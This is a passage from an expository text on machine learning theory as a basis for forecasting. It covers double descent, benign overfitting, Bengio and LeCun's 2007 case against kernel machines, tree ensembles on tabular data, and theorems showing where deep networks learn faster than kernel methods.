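In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak near the threshold and falls again. The table also shows that the second fall can be of little use. With 1,000 inputs, noise barely affects the regression, but mainly because the regression has learned very little. A larger model is better only if its extra parameters help it represent the signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better. Double descent also doesn't contradict the bias-variance decomposition, which never required variance to keep rising.

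### Experiments on double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, introduced the term "double descent" and proposed that the pattern was general. They first used two-layer networks whose first-layer weights were random and fixed, so training them amounts to linear regression on N random features. With 10,000 MNIST digits as training data, test error followed the classical U and then peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier was useless. As N grew further, the error fell below the bottom of the U. The limiting case of infinitely many features, a kernel method, did best.

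They attributed the second fall in test error to smaller norms. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, the scaled norm of the solution was about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve looked smoother. They found the same pattern in networks whose weights were all trained. With 4,000 digits in ten classes, test error peaked at about 40,000 weights (the number of examples times the number of classes), or around 50 hidden units.

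For the 1992 experiment, which used 200 digits and ten classes, the same rule puts the threshold at 2,000 weights, or between seven and eight hidden units. Neal reads the graph as showing that variance starts to fall at about eight. The match may be a coincidence, since Geman and colleagues stopped training early, but their largest networks were probably past a peak, though nobody was looking for one at the time.

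The rule is less reliable for deep networks. Belkin and colleagues calculated that fitting ImageNet might take a billion weights and inferred that many ImageNet networks were still in the classical regime. Yet Inception V3, with fewer than 30 million weights, came close to fitting ImageNet even with random labels.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) replaced the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of training examples on which a given training procedure reaches a training error close to zero. This measure depends on the data and the length of training as well as the network. They conjectured that making a procedure more complex lowers test error when its effective complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise it when the two are close.

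They tested the conjecture on convolutional networks, including ResNets, and on transformers, the networks behind current language models. For the ResNets, they varied the width up to the standard 64 and trained for up to 4,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong, test error peaked at the width at which the network was just large enough to fit the training set. Wrong labels and altered copies of the images both make the training set harder to fit, and adding either one moved the peak toward larger networks, as the conjecture implies.

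More surprisingly, they found that a large network's test error could fall, rise and fall again during a single training run, and that more data sometimes made a model worse. Some transformers translated German into English less well after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000, because the larger set brought them close to the threshold.

The size of the peak depends heavily on label noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with correct labels, the ResNets' test error only leveled off near the threshold, although on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it peaked without added noise. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) explains this by measuring bias and variance separately. As networks grew, bias fell steadily while variance rose and then fell. Label noise made the rise in variance larger. When the rise was small, the fall in bias offset it and test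 error did not peak. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) found no peak for two-layer networks trained on 4,000 correctly labeled MNIST digits, but a clear one when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Belkin and colleagues had seen a peak with the same number of digits and no added noise, so details of training probably matter as well.

The conjecture did well as a prediction, since Belkin and colleagues proposed a general pattern and others then found it in much larger networks. It is less useful for forecasting because Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to choose how small a training error counts as close to zero, and no formula for the width of the region where a larger model can do worse. An engineer would have to train a series of models to find out, which would reveal their test errors anyway.

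### When fitting noise does no harm

Overfitting is benign when a model reproduces noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the shortest solution that fits the data. The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their separate directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Two quantities measure how many directions effectively remain after setting aside the k largest:

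r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k).

If all the remaining variances are equal, both are simply the number of remaining directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, noise adds

k*/n + n/R_{k*}

times its own variance to the error. For overfitting to be benign, this sum has to be small, and so does r₀/n, which controls how much of the signal the regression loses.

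Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten major directions with variance 1, and a million minor ones with variance 0.00001 each. Then r₀ is 20, k* is 10 and R_{k*} is a million. Ignoring constants, noise adds 0.01 + 0.001 times its variance to the error, or about 1%. The regression learns the signal from the ten major directions and stores the noise in the million minor ones, which hardly affect its prediction for a new example. With only 2,000 minor directions, the second term would be at least 0.5, and overfitting would increase the error substantially. Regression on the independent Gaussian inputs in the earlier table fails for another reason. With 1,000 equal directions and 100 examples, r₀/n is 10, and the regression loses most of the signal.

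The conditions are therefore demanding. There must be far more unimportant directions than examples, yet their total variance must be small. In an infinite-dimensional problem with a fixed distribution, variances that shrink like 1/k^1.1 shrink too fast, and those that shrink like 1/k have an infinite sum. Among sequences of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 meet the conditions. A much wider range of variances meets them when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

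The result also depends on which perfect fit training finds. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the shortest weight vector, but other training methods may not. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, whether overfitting is benign can differ between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs. In a linear problem, a forecaster could estimate the variances and check the conditions. A deep network's internal features change during training, so a forecaster has no such list of variances to inspect in advance.

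### Is the peak an artifact?

Standard practices such as regularization and early stopping often remove the peak. In linear regression, the peak comes from combinations of inputs that barely vary in the sample. If a combination has a spread of s, an exact fit multiplies the noise in that direction by 1/s, which can be very large. A penalty of strength λ on the squared norm changes the factor to s/(s² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ). Belkin and colleagues suggested that regularization and early stopping had kept earlier researchers from noticing double descent. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, describes the effect as occurring when models are trained without early stopping or regularization. That is slightly too strong, because some of their experiments showed peaks despite data augmentation or label smoothing, which are mild forms of regularization.

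Another objection is that the horizontal axis of the double descent graph doesn't measure complexity properly. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. The decision-tree experiment by Belkin and colleagues is a clear example. Up to the threshold, they increased complexity by giving a tree more leaves. After it, they averaged more trees. Averaging is a standard way to reduce variance, so it is odd to count it as added complexity. The second descent is largely a result of changing the measure halfway. Wilson makes the related point that networks past the threshold can become more compressible as they grow, and so simpler in the sense that matters for a bound. Wilson also traces double descent to work by the physicist Manfred Opper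 some three decades ago.

Learning theorists had moved away from counting parameters long before. In 1998 Peter Bartlett published a paper whose subtitle includes the claim that "the size of the weights is more important than the size" of the network. He showed that, for two-layer networks in which the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most A, the error rate on new cases exceeds a measure of training error by at most about A³√(log d/n), where d is the number of inputs. This bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units. Forecasters could then cite a published theorem that a very large network could generalize well if its weights stayed small. The theorem did not show that training would keep them small, and Belkin and colleagues note that theory of this kind did not predict the second descent.

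### Language models trained for about one pass

A double-descent peak requires a model that can only just fit its training data, and large language models have usually been far from that point. Hoffmann and colleagues' influential 2022 scaling study recommended around 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Developers also train these models mostly on text that they see about once. The model predicts each batch before learning from it, so its training loss measures its loss on new text. It cannot fit the noise in a fixed sample by seeing it repeatedly.

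Consistent with this reasoning, Jeffares and van der Schaar report that double descent generally does not appear in the main scaling studies of language models, including Hoffmann and colleagues', or in those of image-recognition transformers. They suggest regularization as a possible reason. A forecaster extrapolating loss from one-pass training runs therefore has little reason to allow for a peak or to expect a sudden improvement from a second descent.

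Training on repeated data can bring the peak back. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) trained language models on limited text for many passes and observed double descent in standard models, which predict the next token, and, after many more passes, in diffusion models, which learn to repair corrupted passages. Forecasters who expect developers to run short of new text therefore need measurements from repeated-data training, because they can't tell from a curve fitted to one-pass runs where such a peak would fall.

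## The 2007 argument that kernel machines could not reach AI

In 1992, Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect trained hidden units to do much better than fixed devices such as Gaussian kernels. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued that the difference between trained units and fixed kernels would determine which research could lead to AI. Kernel methods were then among the most popular tools in machine learning. The best known, the support vector machine (SVM), compares each new input with a selection of its training examples. Bengio and LeCun called kernel methods "fundamentally limited in their ability to learn complex high-dimensional functions" and urged researchers who wanted AI to work on deep networks instead.

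Their claim covered the "AI-set", their term for the tasks that an intelligent agent should be able to learn, such as perception, control, planning and language. They did not object to kernel methods for other purposes. In *Towards Human-Level AI*, a set of slides from about 2006 marked as speculative, LeCun wrote that kernel methods "are useful, but they won't take us there", where "there" meant the intelligence of a rat. In *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, from August 2006, he called kernel machines "glorified template matchers" and predicted that they would not solve perception. He also asked whether anyone had solved the problem of training deep networks, and answered "NO!"

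Bengio and LeCun's 2007 claim was a strategic forecast, made while the outcome was open and most of the field was working on something else. It predicted a direction but gave no dates or levels of performance. They supported it with an argument about depth, an argument about local kernels, and a set of experiments.

### The argument from depth

A kernel machine is shallow because it has only one layer, which compares the input with training examples, followed by a weighted sum. A network with one hidden layer is also shallow, while a deep network passes its input through several trainable layers. Shallow learners can approximate any continuous function if they are large enough, so Bengio and LeCun asked how large they would have to be.

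Their clearest example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of N bits contains an odd number of 1s. An XOR gate does this for two bits, and a tree of N − 1 XOR gates does it for N bits in about log₂N layers. A two-layer circuit can instead use AND gates that each recognize a pattern of bits, and an OR gate that combines their outputs. Each AND gate has to check all N bits, because flipping an unchecked bit would change the parity but not the gate's output. The circuit therefore needs a separate AND gate for each of the 2^(N−1) strings with an odd number of 1s. For 32 bits, that is about 2.1 billion AND gates, compared with 31 XOR gates in the tree.

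Bengio and LeCun also cited a theorem by Johan Håstad. He proved that for every depth k, some functions need exponentially many gates in a circuit of depth k but only a modest number at depth k + 1. From this they concluded that "most functions" with a compact deep circuit have no compact shallow one. But the theorem shows only that some such functions exist, and it leaves open whether recognizing a face is one of them.

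Parity is also a poor example against shallow neural networks, because their units can do more than AND and OR gates. One hidden layer of N units can compute the parity of N bits. Unit i outputs 1 if at least i of the bits are 1, and the network adds up these outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1. The total is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1 (for three, 1 − 1 + 1 = 1) and 0 if an even number are (for two, 1 − 1 = 0). Bengio and LeCun describe a version of this network and object that its weights must grow exponentially with N, but alternating weights avoid the problem. Theorists later proved, however, that deep networks can need exponentially fewer units than shallow ones for certain functions.

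Another gap in the argument is its inference from a learner's size to the amount of data it needs. In the August 2007 lecture slides *Deep Architectures for Baby AI*, Bengio reasoned that a very wide shallow circuit needs many examples because it has many adjustable elements. The random-label experiments later showed that the number of weights is a bad guide to how much data a network needs.

### The argument from local kernels

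The second argument is about examples directly. A kernel machine's output has the form

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are training examples and the learner chooses b and the weights αᵢ. With a Gaussian kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²), which is close to 1 when x is near xᵢ and close to 0 when it is several widths σ away. Such a kernel is local, since each example affects predictions only in its own neighborhood.

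Along a straight line, a weighted sum of k Gaussians of equal width, plus a constant, can cross zero at most 2k times. So if some straight line through the input space crosses the boundary between two classes 2k times, a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least k Gaussians to represent that boundary. It also needs at least k training examples, because each Gaussian is centered on one. Bengio and LeCun draw a wavy boundary that a line crosses 19 times, which takes at least ten Gaussians, although a short sine-wave formula would describe all of it.

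Parity is again the extreme case. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so every input's nearest neighbors have the opposite label, and similarity misleads the learner. Bengio and LeCun state a theorem that a Gaussian kernel machine with centers on the possible inputs needs at least 2^(d−1) examples to compute parity on d bits, whatever the kernel's width. For 30 bits, that is over 500 million examples.

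Widening the Gaussians doesn't help. As σ grows, the boundary becomes so smooth that an SVM with a Gaussian kernel turns into a linear classifier. The same tradeoff appears in the classical formula for the error of kernel regression with n examples and d input variables,

C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴.

The first term is variance and the second is squared bias. With the best choice of σ, the error shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)). Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data when d is 1, but 67 million times as much when d is 100. Bengio and LeCun add that if the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, the surface's dimension matters instead. They also stress that the real obstacle is how much the function varies, since a jagged function of one variable can be harder to learn than a smooth function of many.

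The argument also depended on the claim that perception involves highly varying functions. If a letter W slides across an image, a pixel in its path turns from white to black and back four times. A capital U shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with a U a few pixels to the side. Suppose an image contains two small motifs, each of which can appear in any of 10,000 places. A template matcher needs a template for each of the 100 million combinations. Detecting the motifs separately takes 20,000 small detectors, one for each motif in each place.

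The bank of detectors in the last example is also shallow, as Bengio and LeCun point out. It does better because each detector uses only a small patch of the image. The parity theorem doesn't apply to all shallow learners either, since d + 1 Gaussians are enough if the learner may move their centers away from the training examples. The theorem counts against fixed local templates, but it doesn't exclude a simpler boundary that gets nearly all real cases right.

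### The image-recognition comparisons

Bengio and LeCun compared SVMs with convolutional networks on two image collections, MNIST and NORB. NORB contains photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as animals and trucks, taken from many angles under different lighting. The learners trained on 25 of the toys and were tested on the other 25. In the plain version, each toy stands in the center of a uniform background. In the cluttered version, the toys vary in position, size and angle, and other objects and busy backgrounds surround them. The table gives test errors in percent. "Distorted copies" means that the training set included warped versions of the MNIST digits.

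| Task | SVM, Gaussian kernel | Network, one hidden layer | Convolutional networks | SVM on a convolutional network's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 | 1.60 | 0.60–0.80 | – |
| MNIST with distorted copies | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.39–0.49 | – |
| NORB, plain | 11.6 | – | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| NORB, cluttered | 43.3 | – | 7.2 | 5.9 |

The SVM performed respectably on clean digits, slightly better than the ordinary network. On cluttered images, it made six times as many errors as the convolutional network and took nearly twice as long to train. The local-kernel argument implies this pattern, since clutter adds ways for images to vary without changing what they show.

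But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because a convolutional network has the structure of images built in and the SVM received raw pixels. In the last column, an SVM that used the network's learned features beat the network, which suggests that the kernel itself was not the problem.

Fully connected networks allow a fairer test of depth, and the early evidence from them was mixed. In Bengio's MNIST experiments, a network with three to five hidden layers had a test error of 2.4%, worse than the 1.9% of a network with one. Depth helped only after layer-by-layer pretraining, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced in 2006. This method trains each layer in turn, without labels, to model the output of the layer below, and then adjusts the whole network on labeled examples. With pretraining, the error fell to 1.2%. Bengio also reported a comparison on eight artificial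 image tasks. Networks with three pretrained layers did best on five, a network with one pretrained layer on one, and SVMs with Gaussian kernels on the other two.

### Vision, speech and language

Five years later AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Its error rate with five guesses per image was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images, against 26.2% for the runner-up (official results, ImageNet 2012). A later ImageNet analysis found that AlexNet had done better on nearly all 1,000 categories.

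The local-kernel theorem does not apply to the losing systems. Most of them computed hand-designed features, such as statistics of edges and colors, and fed these to a linear classifier. Bengio and LeCun had also discussed that approach, but they objected to it on the practical ground that designing features for each new task takes too much human labor.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the AlexNet paper with a new introduction, gives some direct evidence about depth. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the error rate of the network's top guess by about two percentage points, although each of these layers held no more than 1% of the weights. The effect is real but small compared with AlexNet's lead over its rivals.

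Deep networks also began to take over speech recognition at about the same time, and later translation and language modeling. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers. In speech, the method they replaced was again not a kernel machine but an older statistical model of sounds, which was already hard to optimize. The general forecast that progress on the AI-set would come from deep networks was right in all three fields.

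The predictions about pretraining held up less well. Bengio and LeCun expected it to "break through the problem of training deep networks", though they did not call it strictly necessary, since they also credited ordinary gradient descent on convolutional networks. Bengio saw no hope of labeling enough data by hand. AlexNet, which had eight layers, learned from 1.2 million hand-labeled images, starting from random weights with no unsupervised pretraining. Krizhevsky and colleagues still expected that such pretraining would have helped. They later wrote that many researchers had wrongly concluded that training deep networks from random weights was too difficult, when the networks had lacked labeled data and computing power. Early deep speech systems used layer-by-layer pretraining, but developers dropped it as their datasets grew.

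Bengio's broader point about labels has held up better, since language models get most of their knowledge from unlabeled text. However, training updates all their layers together through next-token prediction, rather than one layer at a time.

### Kernels with the structure of images built in

If the SVM lost on NORB because it compared whole images pixel by pixel, a kernel with a better measure of similarity should do much better. Results from Zhang and colleagues support this. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, their kernel method had a test error of 46%, against 14% for a small Inception network. Its error fell to 17% when they first passed the images through a layer of random, untrained convolutional filters.

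Other researchers derived kernels from deep networks. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it can become equivalent to using a particular kernel, which researchers can calculate without training any network. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed such a kernel for convolutional networks and reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about six percentage points below the corresponding finite network. Later that year Zhiyuan Li and colleagues raised the accuracy to 89%, about the same as AlexNet's. With only a few hundred training images, kernels of this type could beat a standard ResNet.

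These kernels compare small patches and combine the results through many layers, so they have a deep architecture built into a fixed measure of similarity. They are therefore consistent with the 2007 theorem, but they contradict the slogan that kernel machines are only template matchers. On CIFAR-10, they still trailed older networks by a few points and the best networks by somewhat more.

Bengio and LeCun's chapter also objected that most methods for training kernel machines took time at least quadratic in the number of examples, which explains why these kernels are hard to scale up. A table of similarities between all pairs of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images has about 1.6 trillion entries, and each entry of a deep convolutional kernel takes a lot of computation. Gradient descent, by contrast, processes a small batch of examples at a time. This objection applies regardless of how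 much the target function varies, and it became more important as datasets grew.

### Trees and tables

Tabular data, such as bank records or medical measurements, have a row for each case and a column for each variable. The usual tools for such data are built from decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to single columns, such as whether age is above 40, and gives the same prediction for all cases with the same test results.

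Bengio presented a theorem on the limits of single decision trees, similar to the one for Gaussian kernels. A branch that has checked fewer than all d bits still contains equal numbers of odd and even strings, so it can only guess the parity. A tree therefore needs at least 2^d(1 − 2ε) examples to reach an error rate of ε. For 20 bits and an error rate of 10%, that is about 839,000 of the 1,048,576 possible strings.

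In practice people combine many trees. A random forest averages them, and gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Bengio noted that the theorem does not apply to boosted trees, because a sum of n trees can divide the inputs into a number of regions exponential in n. In the wider argument about depth, however, Bengio and LeCun classed many boosting methods as shallow, and LeCun put "boosting with simple weak learners" on his list of methods that would not lead to AI.

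Yet tree ensembles still beat deep networks on tabular data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree ensembles with four kinds of deep network, including two transformers, on 45 datasets. It tried about 400 settings of each model on each dataset, with training sets of at most 10,000 rows in the main comparison. The tree ensembles did better at every tuning budget, even without counting their greater speed.

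The explanation partly reverses the 2007 argument. When Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training labels, so that similar rows had similar labels, the trees lost much of their accuracy and the networks lost very little. From this they inferred that the true functions were irregular and that the networks had been fitting something too smooth. Bengio and LeCun had expected deep networks to be better at learning highly varying functions, but they meant variation that follows a pattern, as in parity or the movement of a letter. A jump in credit risk at a particular income may have no pattern that layers can exploit.

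Another theorem did fit the results. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that if rotating the data makes no difference to a learner, the number of examples it needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant variables. This applies to ordinary networks, whose first layer mixes all the columns, but not to trees, which use one column at a time. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that adding useless columns widened the trees' lead over the simpler networks, as the theorem would suggest. They also rotated their datasets at random, which replaced each column with a mixture of all of them, and the networks then outperformed the trees.

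Tabular tasks are arguably outside the AI-set, so none of this refutes the strategic claim. But the claim would have misled anyone who took it to mean that deep learners outperform other methods on every task. The 2025 survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* still describes boosted trees as a strong baseline and notes that the reported advantages of deep methods sometimes shrink as researchers test them on more datasets.

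By then a different kind of deep network had begun to beat earlier methods on tables. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025, is a transformer trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a whole new table as input, including the labeled rows, and predicts the missing labels without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in a few seconds than the best earlier methods did after hours of tuning. TabICL, a similar model, extended the approach to hundreds of thousands of rows later that year, and in November Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, released a version for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Results on TabArena, a benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues introduced in 2025, were more mixed. Pretrained models did best on small datasets. Other deep networks had caught up with boosted trees when given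 enough tuning and combined in ensembles, but the trees remained competitive.

Deep networks overcame the trees' advantage once researchers gave them a suitable inductive bias by training them on artificial tables. Neither the 2007 theorems nor the 2022 experiments indicated when that would happen.

### Whether the theorem or the experiments carried the forecast

A lower bound on what one learner needs does not guarantee that a rival learner will succeed. The local-kernel theorem could support the prediction that Gaussian kernels on raw pixels would fail at recognizing objects, but it gave no reason to think that deep networks would succeed. In 2006 LeCun himself said that nobody knew how to train deep networks in general. In the terms used earlier, the theorem's q for the success of deep networks equaled b.

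The NORB results did bear on that question, because they showed that a convolutional network trained by ordinary gradient descent could handle clutter that the SVM could not. AlexNet was a much larger network of the same type. A forecaster who extrapolated from NORB would have favored convolutional networks with more data and computing power, while one who followed the theory of the time might have favored layer-by-layer pretraining. LeCun also put experiments first in his December 2007 talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, saying, "When empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong."

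The theorem still added some support to the forecast for vision. The experiments covered only five categories of toys, so the SVM's failure could have been a quirk of the dataset. The theorem gave a reason to expect the gap to widen as images varied in more ways, and the step from plain to cluttered NORB was a small test of that prediction. The experiments therefore raised p, the probability that the theorem's premises fit, for local kernels on raw images. They did not raise it for hand-designed features, which turned out to be the main competition in 2012.

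The chapter reported no comparable experiments on language or reasoning. Its forecast for those areas rested on the idea that complex concepts are composed of simpler ones, so a learner should build them up in layers. Bengio and LeCun offered this as a plausible assumption rather than a theorem, and supported it with analogies to circuits and to how children learn. It was probably the most valuable part of their case.

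## Theorems that deep networks learn faster than kernel methods

Bengio and LeCun showed that Gaussian kernels needed enormous numbers of examples for some tasks, but they could not show that deep networks needed fewer. Proving that a network learns faster requires an upper bound on its error and a lower bound on the other method's error, for the same target functions. Theorists have published many such pairs of bounds since 2017. These bounds build on older approximation results, which concern how many units a network needs to represent a function but not how many examples it needs to learn one.

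### Approximation with adjustable units

A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of its units, each of which responds to some direction in the input space. Training adjusts both the directions and the weights. A polynomial or a Fourier series is also a weighted sum, but fitting one adjusts only the weights.

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, showed how much this difference can matter. Fourier analysis writes a function f as a combination of waves. Barron considered the functions for which

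C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite, where ω is a wave's frequency and |f̂(ω)| its strength, so that C measures how much the function oscillates. For every such function and every n, some network with n units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/n on a ball of radius r. If a designer fixes the n terms in advance, the error on the worst function with a given C cannot shrink faster than about n^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, halving the error takes twice as many adjustable units, but 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as many fixed terms.

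The upper bound holds because the target is an average over infinitely many possible units. The average of n units drawn at random from the right distribution approximates it with a squared error that shrinks like 1/n in any dimension. The lower bound holds because waves of the same frequency can point in exponentially many directions, and a fixed set of terms has to cover nearly all of them.

Barron's theorem gave a reason to doubt Geman and colleagues' low expectations of adjustable units long before the outcome was known, but it covered only networks with one hidden layer. Barron also warned that C can grow exponentially with d, and that no known algorithm had been proven to find accurate networks in polynomial time.

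Barron's companion paper, *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, bounds the error of a network fitted to N examples. With a suitable number of units, the error is at most of order C√((d/N) log N), so quadrupling the data roughly halves the bound for any number of inputs d.

### What depth adds

The best-known argument for depth uses a sawtooth. Its building block is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0. Two ReLUs are enough to compute it on that interval:

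T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

Feeding the output of T into a second copy of T gives two teeth, because the first copy sweeps through the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further copy doubles the number of teeth. A chain of L copies has 2L units and produces a function with 2^L − 1 corners. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU adds at most one corner, so the network needs at least 2^L − 1 units to produce the same function. For L = 20, the chain has 40 units, while the network with one hidden layer needs more than a million.

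*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended this to shallower networks of any fixed depth and to approximate matches. The proof counts how often a function crosses the level 1/2. A ReLU network with l layers and m units crosses it at most about 2(2m/l)^l times along any line, so extra units raise the base while extra layers raise the exponent. A function with few crossings must often be on the opposite side of 1/2 from a function with many. If the target has 1,000 alternating intervals and the approximation has 100, the approximation is wrong throughout at least 40% of the target's intervals.

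The theorem states that for every k, some network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that differs by at least 1/64 on average from that of any network with at most k layers and 2^k units. Forecasters can take only limited evidence from this, because the deep network has fewer than 2^k units only when k is at least 13, which requires at least 4,402 layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

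Telgarsky's theorem also covers boosted decision trees, which need about 2^(k³) nodes in total to approximate the same function. Yet boosted trees beat deep networks on most of the tabular data that Grinsztajn and colleagues tested in 2022. The two results are compatible because tabular data such as bank records presumably don't contain a sawtooth pattern with thousands of teeth, but a forecast based on the theorem would have wrongly favored deep networks.

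*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage disappears if one measures a network by the size of its weights instead of the number of its units, because representing the sawtooth at any depth takes a norm that grows exponentially with L. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), which gave an earlier and simpler version of the argument, had already noted that the function's slope reaches 2^k and that a statistical analysis based on slopes could "erase the benefits of depth". Unless a learner already favors repeating patterns, it needs examples on nearly every tooth, even if a small network could represent the whole function.

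### The fastest possible rate for smooth functions

A learner has to estimate its weights from noisy examples, and for smooth functions statisticians know how fast the best possible learner can do this. Suppose the target has smoothness s, meaning roughly that its first s derivatives are bounded, and that the inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube. Divide the cube into cells of width h and fit a polynomial in each. Within a cell, the target differs from a polynomial by about h^s, so the squared bias is about h^(2s). Each cell contains about nh^d of the n examples, and averaging over them leaves a variance of about 1/(nh^d). The total error is about

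h^(2s) + 1/(nh^d).

Smaller cells reduce the bias but contain fewer examples. The two terms balance when h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives an error of about n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) is minimax, meaning that no method can reduce its worst-case error over the class any faster. Suppose a smooth bump of height about h^s is added to the target in every cell, and a coin toss decides whether each bump points up or down. At the balancing width, each bump is about as large as the noise that remains after averaging the cell's examples, so any learner will get the direction wrong in a substantial share of the cells. The resulting squared error is about h^(2s), which at this width is about n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

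With s = 2 and d = 100, the error shrinks like n^(−1/26). Halving it takes 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as much data, the figure from the 2007 argument, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10²⁶ times as much. If the target effectively varies in only four dimensions and the learner can exploit this, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2). Halving it then takes four times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much.

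Bengio and LeCun counted this limit against Gaussian kernels, but it applies to every learner, including deep networks, and kernel methods can reach it. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively*, point out that this makes it hard to show any advantage for networks if the target is assumed only to be smooth. To prove superiority, a theorist has to choose another class of targets.

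### Target functions on which networks win

One option is a function built up in steps that each use only a few variables. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that networks learn such compositions at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors. If step i has smoothness βᵢ and uses tᵢ variables, the rate is the slowest among the steps of

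n^(−2βᵢ*/(2βᵢ* + tᵢ)),

where βᵢ* is βᵢ multiplied, for each later step, by that step's smoothness or by 1, whichever is smaller. The total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. The adjustment from βᵢ to βᵢ* is there because a rough later step magnifies errors made in an earlier one.

Schmidt-Hieber compared networks with wavelet series on targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness 1. With n samples, the network's error shrinks like n^(−2/3) for any d. The error of a wavelet series, which adds up fixed local waves of different sizes, cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(2+d)). This lower bound doesn't cover all kernel methods. A kernel that compared inputs by their sums would match the network's rate, but its designer would have to know beforehand that only the sum matters. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, weights between −1 and 1, and a network in which most weights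 are zero.

Imaizumi and Fukumizu studied functions that are smooth within separate regions but can jump at the boundaries, as brightness does at the edge of an object. If the function has smoothness β inside the regions and the boundaries have smoothness α, networks trained on n examples with D inputs reach the minimax rate, the slower of n^(−2β/(2β+D)) and n^(−α/(α+D−1)). No linear estimator reaches this rate. These methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weights depend only on the inputs, and they include nearest neighbors and kernel ridge regression, the standard kernel method for predicting numbers. In a small experiment with two inputs and 100 to 1,500 examples, a network with three units per hidden layer always had a lower error than two kernel methods and a Fourier series.

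Hayakawa and Suzuki's theorem covers an even simpler case, a function of one variable that is constant except for a few jumps. The network's error shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, while the error of linear estimators shrinks no faster than 1/√n. They also consider wider classes of functions that are sparse combinations of patterns, such as a recording made up of one person's speech sounds. The gap between the two methods widens as the combinations become sparser.

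In *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness* (Suzuki and Nitanda, 2019), the target's smoothness differs by direction. Shifting a photograph slightly, for example, hardly changes what it shows. If βⱼ is the smoothness in direction j, the relevant quantity is

β̃ = 1/(1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d),

and the network's error shrinks like n^(−2β̃/(2β̃+1)). Suppose two of 100 directions have smoothness 2 and the other 98 have smoothness 98. The reciprocals add up to 2, so β̃ is 1/2 and the rate is n^(−1/2), the same as for a function with smoothness 2 in four variables. The inputs themselves may fill all 100 dimensions.

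The table uses these rates to show how many times more data each method needs to halve its error in particular cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target function | Deep network | Rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness 2 in 100 variables | 67 million | 67 million (kernel methods) |
| Function with smoothness 1 of the sum of 100 variables | 2.8 | at least 2 × 10¹⁵ (wavelet series) |
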